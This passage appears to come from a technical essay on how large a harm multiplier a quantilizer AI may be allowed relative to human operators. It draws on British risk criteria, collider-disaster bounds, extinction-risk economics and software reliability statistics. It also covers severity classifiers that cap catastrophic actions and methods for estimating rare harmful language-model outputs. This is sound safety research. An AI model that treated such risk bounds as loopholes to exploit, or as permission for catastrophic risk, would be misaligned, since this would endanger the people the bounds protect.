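| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | almost none |
| 1 | 0.0075 | 0.023 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 179 | 50% |

The extreme tail contributes little to expected deaths when the slope is 2, but accounts for nearly all of them when the slope is 0.5. With the shallower slope, half of the expected deaths come from one kind of accident that happens once in 89 million years, and about 82% come from accidents that kill a billion people or more. Yet about nine centuries in ten would pass without a single death. An operator who chose M from the accident record would be relying on the part of the curve that contributes least to expected deaths.

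### Extending the British line to everyone alive

The British limit allows accidents that kill 50 or more people at most once in 5,000 years. A line through that point with a slope of 1 allows an accident that kills 8 billion people a frequency of about 1.25 × 10⁻¹² per year, and a line with a slope of 2 allows about 8 × 10⁻²¹ per year. The extended case could have an M of 10 under the first line, because that line is parallel to the human curve, but only 6 × 10⁻⁸ under the second.

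These limits are even smaller per decision. With 10,000 decisions a year and M = 100, the slope-1 figure requires a human baseline of about 1 in a billion billion per decision. If everyone alive made 10,000 decisions a year at that level of risk, they would cause extinction about once in 10,000 years.

HSE made its criterion for single industrial sites, and 8 billion deaths is 160 million times the 50 deaths it was set for. Ministers and regulators made no decision about extinction when they judged Canvey Island, so the extended figures have no authority as limits. But part of the reasoning still applies. If each additional death counts at least as much as the one before, the permitted frequency must fall at least in proportion to the number of deaths, and a slope of 1 is the least strict line that meets this condition.

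The British limit on individual risk to the public would be far too weak here on its own. It would let one plant run a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, which amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year.

Giving each site its own allowance doesn't work for extinction risk. People who live near one chemical plant are mostly out of reach of the others, but everyone is exposed to every possible cause of extinction. If each of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites used the slope-1 allowance, the total extinction risk would be about 1.75 in a billion a year. A limit on extinction risk would therefore have to cover all sources together, with each AI system getting a share.

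### How physicists judged collider disasters

Physicists have had to decide what chance of destroying the Earth is small enough to accept. They first faced this question with the atomic bomb, when scientists at Los Alamos considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and found strong physical reasons why it could not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck years later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. With a little over 2 billion people alive in 1945, that threshold corresponds to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

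In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003; published in *Risk Analysis* in 2004), Kent could find no calculation behind Compton's number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought the number far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up. The number is still a rare record of the risk a senior scientist considered acceptable, though in wartime, when an enemy might have built the bomb first.

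In 1999, the public worried about the new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One fear was that it could produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter it touched into strange matter until it had consumed the planet. Physicists had convincing theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for astronomical evidence, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the strangelets should have destroyed the Moon or visibly affected the stars.

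*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar and colleagues, 1999) concluded from the observed rate of exploding stars that the chance of a rapid catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years of operation. Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon to derive bounds ranging from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious their assumptions were.

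These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may well be zero. Kent argues that anyone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that large. The same question applies to a quantilizer, whose guarantee is also an upper bound.

Both groups at first overstated how reassuring their bounds were. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but if the risk were as high as their bound allowed, the Earth would probably not last that long. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error. They withdrew such remarks after Kent criticized them, but Kent understood that the US government had authorized the experiments partly on the basis of the original paper.

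Collisions in the heavy-ion experiments planned at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, would be about 30 times as energetic, and Dar and colleagues calculated that this would cut the safety margin by a factor of about 50,000. The same factor would weaken a bound of 2 in 100 million to about 1 in 1,000. Dar and colleagues recommended finding better evidence or relying more on theory.

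CERN's later safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), argued from the fact that the Earth, the Sun and denser stars have survived being hit by some cosmic rays with more energy than the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) can produce. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how CERN had once relied on the theory that tiny black holes would evaporate immediately, then stopped relying on it and commissioned new work. One physicist who had worked on a safety report later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion".

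A change of argument shows how hard it is to support a very small probability, though it is not evidence of danger. It is hard because, as *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out, the chance that the argument is flawed may be far larger than the probability it yields. Kent wanted institutions to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. Otherwise, people judge the number already knowing which number they need.

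### Kent's proposed limits

Kent calculates expected deaths. With 6 billion people alive at the time, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone corresponds to 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance to 60,000. Kent thinks it clear that RHIC would never have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Multiplying the probability by the world's population is the ordinary way to calculate expected deaths. The head of CERN's panel called it "absurd", but rejecting it means explaining why 120 deaths matter less when they come as a small chance of losing everyone.

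By this argument, a risk is negligible only if the expected number of deaths is well below one, so the total chance of catastrophe must be well below 1.6 in 10 billion.

Kent gets a stricter limit from British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators to keep reducing the risk from a disposal site until it was below 1 in a million a year for the people most exposed. Kent assumes an accident there would kill about five people. An accident that kills 6 billion would kill over a billion times as many people, so its probability should be over a billion times lower, or about 1 in a million billion a year. Kent calls even this figure highly risk tolerant, because it includes no extra aversion to catastrophe and assigns no value to future lives.

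The final step is to count future generations. If 10 billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, extinction now would prevent about 100 million billion lives. That is 10 million times the present population, so the limit becomes 10 million times stricter.

The table shows how these limits and the "asteroid test" apply to the extended case. Under the asteroid test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is lower than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid.

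| Limit on the chance of extinction | Permitted chance per year | Largest M in the extended case |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion | 8,000 |
| Kent, one expected death over ten years | 1.6 in 100 billion | 130 |
| British line, slope 1 | 1.25 in a trillion | 10 |
| Kent, from radioactive waste policy | 1 in a million billion | 0.008 |
| British line, slope 2 | 8 in a thousand billion billion | 0.00000006 |
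| Kent, with future lives | 1 in 10,000 billion billion | 0.0000000008 |

Kent meant the acceptable risk to be well below each of his figures, so the values of M in those rows are generous. The waste-policy limit has the same slope of 1 as the milder British line, but it is about 1,000 times stricter because it starts from a stricter rule for small accidents. That starting point is debatable, because the figure of 1 in a million was partly a level at which operators could stop making improvements, and the Board's upper limit was 1 in 100,000. Starting from the upper limit would raise the permitted M from 0.008 to 0.08, but the human operators would still exceed it.

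### How much a catastrophe should count

The disagreement behind these figures is partly moral. On the expected-value view, which is the most favorable to a single multiplier, the badness of a catastrophe is proportional to the number of people it kills. At M = 10, the extended case has at most 0.23 expected deaths a year, and someone who takes this view and accepts that total has no further reason to object to the part that comes from extinction.

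Others give catastrophes extra weight. *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes increasingly strict principles from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The mildest requires regulators to consider catastrophes even when they are very unlikely. A stricter one adds a margin of safety, like an insurance premium, and the size of the margin depends on its cost. The strictest requires regulators to identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

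Farber also describes a method, α-maxmin, for cases where experts have different models and nobody knows which is right. The decision-maker works out the expected value of each option under the most pessimistic and the most optimistic model, then averages the two, with a weight of α on the pessimistic one. Suppose one model puts the human operators' chance of causing extinction at 1 in 100 billion a year, and another at 1 in a million billion. Value each death at £2 million and each halving of q at £100,000 a year, as in the ALARP calculation, and ignore smaller accidents. Each unit of M then costs £160,000 a year under the pessimistic model and £16 under the optimistic one. The best M is roughly

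M ≈ 0.9 / α.

Equal weights give an M of 1.8, and a weight of 1% on the pessimistic model gives 89. α expresses an attitude to uncertainty, so more data about the site can't determine its value. Data could only bring the two models closer together, which would make α matter less.

A ban on any chance of the worst case would forbid the human staff as well, so a ban on the means is more workable. The biology laboratory could keep no live samples of dangerous pathogens, or its operator could remove from the base distribution every action that opens the sample store. Such a ban holds at every M, but someone has to identify the dangerous actions first.

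Counting future generations changes the numbers more than any of these attitudes to risk. Reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in a trillion saves 0.008 expected lives among people now alive, worth £16,000 at £2 million per life. If Kent's estimate of future lives is included, the same reduction saves 100,000 expected lives, worth £200 billion. Shulman and Thornley object in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that a prominent argument of this kind would require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk, so a democratic government can't base its policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

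Kent asks whether it would be far worse to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone. People who answer yes give great weight to future lives, because the immediate deaths are nearly the same in both cases. Those who answer no can ignore the last row of the table but still have to deal with the 1 in a million billion figure.

### Paralysis and tiny probabilities

Limits this strict might stop many useful activities besides collider experiments. Kent replies that regulators already work with risks of 1 in a million, and that research aimed at a specific danger can often lower the bound on the risk by many orders of magnitude. Brookhaven, for example, could have done more theoretical work and tested the physics cautiously before running the full experiment. People would have to reconsider a strict policy if it proved impossible to apply consistently, but Kent wants to see actual examples first.

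The reply is convincing for a collider, where the feared mechanism is specific and cosmic rays have already produced similar collisions. It is less convincing for ordinary work, because almost any decision could conceivably lead to disaster. A limit of 1 in a million billion a year, divided among 10,000 decisions, is 1 in 10 billion billion for each. No office could demonstrate a risk that low, with or without AI. It makes more sense to require such a demonstration only where someone can describe how the role could lead to a global catastrophe.

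*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that a larger possible disaster deserves attention at a lower probability. In a related objection, critics compare this to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money by threatening a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the cost of paying. If tiny probabilities always count, anyone could block a project by imagining a big enough disaster, even if nobody can check the claim. The paper answers that the objection is irrelevant to AI at present, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

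That answer works for the most advanced AI systems but not for a quantilizer that assigns meeting rooms. For such a system, a better reply is that there are tiny, speculative chances of both benefit and harm. Kent accepts that an experiment may have a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves very many lives, and may also have unforeseen harmful effects. If nobody can describe a mechanism for either, an analyst has little reason to let one of them decide the matter. But the harm should count if someone can describe a mechanism only for the harm.

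### Risks that inaction leaves in place

Refusing a new technology leaves other dangers in place, and the asteroid test is a crude way to account for them. An asteroid 10 kilometers across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. If such an impact had a 10% to 100% chance of ending humanity, the natural risk of extinction would be 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million a year. Kent reports that people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed accepting artificial risks below such a level. But people don't usually excuse avoidable deaths because far more people die of natural causes. A company that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself that way. Asteroid impacts may also be preventable.

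The argument is much stronger when the new technology would reduce the existing danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would cure aging and raise this to 1,400. Launching it increases average life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

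(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x can be up to 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

The 97% cutoff depends on valuing the thousandth extra year as much as the first. If people valued n remaining years at the square root of n, the cutoff would be 83%. The calculation also covers only people now alive, and it compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research that gradually lowers the risk, delaying the launch is often better, typically by a few years or less unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports an opposing argument, that faster technological progress can bring safety sooner.

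Whether a risk is tolerable depends on the best available alternative, which may be neither inaction nor full-speed development. In one scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research before resuming development. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%, but loses 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If such a plan were feasible, the benefits of superintelligence would not justify accepting the 75% risk.

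The added risk from a higher M can be offset only by risks that the quantilizer's own selectivity reduces. Suppose a quantilizer runs an asteroid-warning system whose human operators have the same small chance of causing extinction as in the extended case. If its better decisions removed 1% of a natural extinction risk of 1 in a billion a year, M could rise to about 81 before the added risk exceeded the reduction. A quantilizer that runs a chemical plant doesn't reduce the risk from asteroids, so its operator can't use that reduction to justify a higher M.

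### How much extinction risk large benefits could justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for much higher living standards. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Society should keep using the AI as long as

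yearly chance of extinction × v ≤ yearly growth in consumption.

With these figures, it should stop when v reaches 10. If the yearly chance of extinction were 2%, the threshold would be 5, so it should never start.

People value their lives more as they get richer, but how quickly v rises depends on the utility function, which converts consumption into welfare. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a cumulative 33% chance of extinction. A common alternative uses a coefficient of risk aversion to set how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before, and v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%. That takes four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

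A second model treats the danger as a one-time gamble taken when society adopts the technology. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the yearly death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

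Infinite consumption adds little welfare when the coefficient is 2, because welfare then has an upper bound and people in rich countries have already reached six-sevenths of it. Gaining the last seventh at once would justify a risk of about 14% if consumption would otherwise stay constant. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver about half of that gain anyway, which lowers the justifiable risk to 7.1%.

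Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction much more than wealth does. Jones explains that a lower death rate is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so its value doesn't shrink as people get richer. Giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk toward zero if AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too.

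Jones describes the yearly risks in the first model as made up, and the models are more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for setting a limit. They treat a certain loss of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of losing everyone, although many people consider extinction worse. They also leave out spending on safety, which *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) examines. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head. In most of the cases the paper considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. So a developer who cites the benefits of AI to justify a risk should also show that it has already made the risk reductions that are worth their cost.

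If v is 6, a permanent 1% increase in everyone's consumption would justify a one-time extinction risk of about 1 in 600. This is more than a billion times the yearly figure from the British line with a slope of 1. Much of the gap comes from the size of the benefit, since the British line was for a chemical works and Jones's technology makes the whole world richer. A quantilizer's developer should count only the benefit of a smaller q, which for one site is a tiny fraction of world consumption.

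### One multiplier or a shrinking one

A regulator with extra aversion to catastrophe would want M to fall as accidents get larger. The table shows the M that each of three lines through the British point would permit in the extended case.

| Deaths | M with slope 1 | M with slope 1.5 | M with slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 10 | 71 | 500 |
| 50 or more | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 or more | 10 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
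| 1 million or more | 10 | 0.07 | 0.0005 |
| 8 billion | 10 | 0.0008 | 0.00000006 |

A plain quantilizer can't vary M with severity as the last two columns require, because it has no information about severity and its one setting, q, gives every action the same cap. The regulator therefore has to apply the smallest M in the column to every action. With a slope of 1.5, that M is 0.0008, which no quantilizer can guarantee, even though an M of 71 would be acceptable for accidents that kill one person.

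The multiplier may grow with severity, because large disasters usually take several bad decisions and the multiplier's ceiling compounds with each one. At q = 0.1, the ceiling is 10 times the human rate for an accident that takes one bad decision and 1,000 times for a catastrophe that takes three.

A designer can get a shrinking multiplier by adding information about severity. Suppose a classifier sorts actions into ordinary ones, with a cap of M, and potentially catastrophic ones, with a lower cap of m. If the classifier wrongly treats a share e of the catastrophic harm as ordinary, the ceiling on catastrophes that need only one decision is

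(1 − e) × m + e × M times the human rate.

With M = 10, m = 1 and a classifier that misses a tenth of the harm, the ceiling is 1.9. Blocking the catastrophic actions entirely (m = 0) lowers it to 1. Even then, the ceiling falls to the 0.0008 in the table only if the classifier misses no more than 0.008% of the harm. Like a filter, the lower cap doesn't cover catastrophes that the designers fail to recognize, so these still get the full factor of 10.

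A cruder approach is to choose q separately for each role, according to the worst accident the role could cause. The laboratory could let a quantilizer with M = 100 order supplies and schedule equipment, as long as those decisions could not affect the pathogen store, which people would control. This requires no judgment about individual actions, but somebody has to make sure the two roles stay separate, because a high-scoring equipment schedule might turn off the store's freezers overnight.

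## Whether the human baseline can be measured well enough

The standard site's rate of one fatal accident per 10 million operator decisions is an assumption. At a real site, somebody would have to estimate that rate. The permitted M is usually a limit divided by the estimate, so an error in the estimate makes M wrong by the same factor. If people cause ten times as much harm as an analyst believes, a quantilizer with an M of 10 could cause 100 times as much harm as the analyst believes people cause.

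### The rule of three

Suppose every decision has the same small chance p of causing a fatal accident, independently of the others. The chance of making n decisions without one is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident, an analyst rules out every value of p that would give such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

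p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, if no accidents occur in n decisions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the accident rate is about 3/n. To confirm that operators cause no more than one fatal accident in 10 million decisions, an analyst therefore needs 30 million decisions without one, which would take 3,000 years at a site with 10,000 decisions a year. Confirming that accidents with 1,000 deaths happen no more than once in a million years at a site takes 3 million site-years without such an accident.

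Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that no fatal accident occurs. Operators whose true rate is exactly one fatal accident per 10 million decisions have only a 5% chance of completing 30 million decisions without one. If one accident occurs, the analyst needs about 47 million decisions to support the same claim.

The British criterion line allows 0.01 fatal accidents a year. After Y years without one, the upper bound on the human rate is 3/Y a year, so the record supports an M of

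0.01 / (3/Y) = Y/300.

Thirty clean years at one site therefore support an M of 0.1, and supporting even imitation takes 300 years. Pooling sites would help. If Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites were all alike, they would accumulate 3,000 site-years in just over two years, but 3 million site-years would take more than 2,000 years.

That calculation considers only whether an accident kills anyone. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, where the tolerable frequency is much lower, 3,000 site-years without a fatal accident support an M of only 0.01. The analyst has to extrapolate from smaller accidents instead, and the result depends on the slope of the human curve. If that slope is 0.5 instead of 1, accidents with 1,000 deaths are 32 times as frequent, and the permitted M falls from 10 to 0.3.

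### What testing can establish

Aviation engineers have also faced this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that must have at most a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software exactly at that limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so observing one failure would take an average of more than a million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000.

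Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because the common ones appear first and each later one takes longer to find. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated that the last bug that needed fixing would take about 340,000 years to show up.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude from a clean record. After a time t without failure, the chance of a further time s without failure is

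t / (t + s).

A system that has run for some time without a failure has even odds of lasting as long again. Fifty years without a failure at the standard site would give even odds of another 50, but less than a 5% chance of another 1,000. An observer can be more confident only with strong prior reasons to trust the system, which Littlewood and Strigini thought developers of complex software rarely had.

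*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. Driving that distance would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving, though Waymo's driverless fleet has since come close to 275 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The same precision would take 96,000 years at the standard site.

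*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if its mileage were all anyone knew about it. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, which gives some initial confidence in its safety. But the post concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove, because confidence after safe driving depends heavily on prior confidence.

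Analysts can estimate the rate of rare accidents by measuring the separate mistakes that lead to them. Suppose a fatal accident at the standard site requires two mistakes, each of which operators make about once in 3,200 decisions. A year's records would contain about three of each. If the mistakes are independent, multiplying their rates gives about one accident in 10 million decisions. But a tired crew or a confusing emergency makes both mistakes more likely. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in software, where programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the first mistake makes the second ten times as likely, accidents are ten times as frequent as calculated, and the British line permits an M of 1 instead of 10.

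Another way is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept that this can work for a system that receives inputs rarely and processes them quickly, and a quantilizer at the standard site might qualify. If a simulator could test each decision in a tenth of a second, 30 million decisions would take 35 days. Someone would still have to determine which simulated decisions would have killed people. Human operators cannot work that fast, so the method helps measure the machine much more than the people it replaces.

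### New estimates of rare AI failures

Since 2025, researchers have found ways to estimate the risk of some rare AI failures with far fewer tests. A language model that refuses a dangerous request on most attempts may comply on a few, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability of a harmful answer to each test query, fits a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolates to a larger number of queries. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test queries and real-world queries come from the same distribution.

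Another approach is to make failures more common and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. Five hundred samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 this way. By the rule of three, ordinary sampling would need 30,000 harmless answers just to show that the probability was no higher than that.

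The efficiency gain can be much smaller. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses a model partway through its answers and uses more computation on those that seem likely to become harmful. The method's estimates are correct on average. But for a story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 attempts, the best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and the estimates typically varied from run to run by more than the probability being estimated.

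*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, a range that includes the standard site's rate. Parulekar and Liu estimated how often small models of one to four layers would produce a particular word or symbol. Some existing methods never found the event and returned an estimate of zero. That error would be dangerous when choosing M, because with a baseline of zero, any M would satisfy the limit. Parulekar and Liu suggest that people auditing catastrophic risks may prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

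All these methods need a way to recognize the failures they count, so they do little to help measure the unforeseen harms that make a quantilizer's guarantee attractive.

### Errors in imitating people

If a quantilizer draws from a learned model of human behavior that causes r times as much harm as people do, the quantilizer can cause at most r × M times the human level of harm.

The training records may not reveal a large r. Suppose the model learns from 200,000 decisions made at the standard site over 20 years, none of them fatal. By the rule of three, such records are consistent with any fatal rate up to about 1 in 67,000, which is 150 times the true human rate. A model could take fatal actions that often and still match the operators on more than 99.99% of decisions. At q = 0.1, the ceiling would be 1,500 times the human rate instead of 10 times. The model could also be safer than the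 operators, since its training records contain no fatal mistakes, but those records can't show whether it is safer or more dangerous.

Littlewood and Strigini identify two possible errors in judging a new product by the record of similar ones. The sample may misrepresent the older products, and the new product may differ from them in an important way. They found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A model of human operators has the same problem, especially in emergencies that the records don't include.

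The best remedy is to measure the model itself, by sampling its decisions in a simulator. For a fixed limit such as the British line, the human rate is then no longer needed, because

largest permitted M = limit / harm rate of the model.

In this formula, M is 1/q, the factor applied to the model's own harm. A rule that compares the machine with people, such as the French requirement of equal overall safety, permits 1/q to be at most 1/r, and calculating r still requires knowing how much harm people cause.

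### When the calculation may be wrong

Where there are too few accidents to count, analysts calculate their frequency from models of the plant and its operators. Ord and colleagues point out that such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

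In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1 in a million, so the full probability of the catastrophe is about 1,000 times the report's figure.

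The analysts' true flaw rate is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. An argument can also fail because its theory is wrong or its model leaves out something important, even if every calculation is correct.

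The effect on M depends on how small the claimed baseline is. For accidents with 1,000 deaths at the standard site, the claimed frequency is once in a million years. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed and the true frequency is once in 10,000 years. The combined frequency is then about double the claim, so the maximum M under the British line falls from 10 to 5.

The problem is worse for extinction. In the extended case, the operators claim a 1.25 in 10 trillion chance of killing everyone each year. Suppose the argument for this figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that, if it is flawed, the chance of extinction is 1 in a billion a year. The combined chance is nine times what the operators claim, and the permitted M falls from 10 to 1.1. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, M falls to 0.12. Reducing the claimed figure to zero would barely raise M, because nearly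 all the calculated risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

This is also why extremely small figures offer little extra reassurance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the Large Hadron Collider, but no human argument is reliable enough on its own to support a number that small.

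Ord and colleagues argue that when a claimed probability is already close to zero, correcting an unknown flaw could raise it a lot but lower it only slightly. Although any argument might be flawed, a second, independent argument can help show that a risk is small. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in a million. For a human baseline, accident records and a model of the plant could serve as separate arguments, provided the analysts didn't adjust the model to fit the records.

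### Choosing M from an uncertain baseline

A regulator can use the best estimate of the baseline, the average of its possible values weighted by their probability, or an upper confidence bound. The table shows the M that the British line would permit in the standard case for each choice. The calculation assumes that errors in the estimate follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so the true rate is as likely to be ten times the estimate as a tenth of it.

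| The true rate is 95% certain to be less than | M from the best estimate | M from the average | M from the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the estimate | 10 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 10 times the estimate | 10 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 100 times the estimate | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the uncertainty is a factor of 100, the permitted M could be 10 or 0.1, depending only on which figure the regulator uses. The average is almost as strict as the upper bound because most of it comes from a small chance of a very high accident rate. The average is the natural choice for ALARP, which compares costs with expected harm. The upper bound suits a limit that people are entitled to rely on.

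When the rule compares a machine with people, a cautious regulator should use a lower bound on the human rate, because overestimating human harm makes the machine look safer than it is. Kalra and Paddock would count a self-driving car as safer only if the upper bound on its rate is below the human rate. They treat the human rate as known, which is reasonable for American road deaths, of which there were nearly 33,000 in 2013, but not for accidents that happen once in 1,000 years.

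A simpler method is to divide M by a safety factor. A factor of 10 would lower the M allowed under the British line from 10 to 1. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for a safety margin to cover errors in developers' assessments and safeguards that fail. A safety factor protects people only if it is at least as large as the error. A regulator who also uses an upper bound counts the same uncertainty twice.

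Where data are scarce, regulators can ask experts. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgment to remain important because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The estimate needs to include the experts' own doubts. Suppose an expert is 99.9% sure that the chance of a fatal mistake is at most 1 in 10 million per decision. In the worst case, a fatal mistake is certain if the expert is wrong, so the remaining 0.1% of doubt adds a chance of 1 in 1,000, 10,000 times the figure the expert gave.

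The last response is precaution, which means choosing a safe option without waiting for a better estimate. An upper bound that gives an M of 0.1 means that nobody has shown the human operators meet the limit, not that they are dangerous. An AI that exactly imitated them (M = 1) would at least add no risk, whatever the true baseline is. The operator could also store less of the dangerous material, which would make the worst accident smaller however often it happens.

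### Whether the numbers give false assurance

Some engineers think it is better to give no number than an unreliable one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives no guidance on methods of predicting reliability because those methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed". An M of 10 looks exact even if the baseline behind it could be wrong by a factor of 100. A company that wants a larger M can also choose the assumptions that produce one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that uncertain estimates let companies reach the result they want and make it look plausible.

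Koessler and colleagues nevertheless support limits on risk, because companies decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a system, and without a stated limit they do so implicitly. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself an option. Numbers can also help engineers find ways to improve safety. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that where engineers can measure software reliability, they may miss some reductions in risk if they merely follow a standard.

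The reply is especially strong for a quantilizer, which can't run until someone sets q. An operator who sets q at 0.1 and says the site meets the British line is implicitly claiming that people cause a fatal accident there no more than once in 1,000 years. If the operator states that claim explicitly, an inspector can ask for the evidence.

The objection is still a good reason not to base the decision on a single number. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions about AI but not determine them until the estimates are more reliable. For M, this means publishing the range with the best estimate and explaining which end of the range the decision relies on. If 30 clean years are the only evidence about the standard site, the operator can't justify an M of 10 from the middle of the range, because the record alone supports an M of no more than 0.1.

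## Risk thresholds and marginal risk in AI policy

Someone must decide how much harm is too much before a regulator can choose which end of a range of risk estimates to rely on. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have published safety frameworks that set out when they will add safeguards, delay a model or stop developing it. Most of these decisions depend on what the model can do. When a framework does consider how much harm a model adds, it usually compares that harm with the harm that would occur without the model. This comparison is the closest current practice to a harm multiplier.

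### Limits on risk and limits on capability

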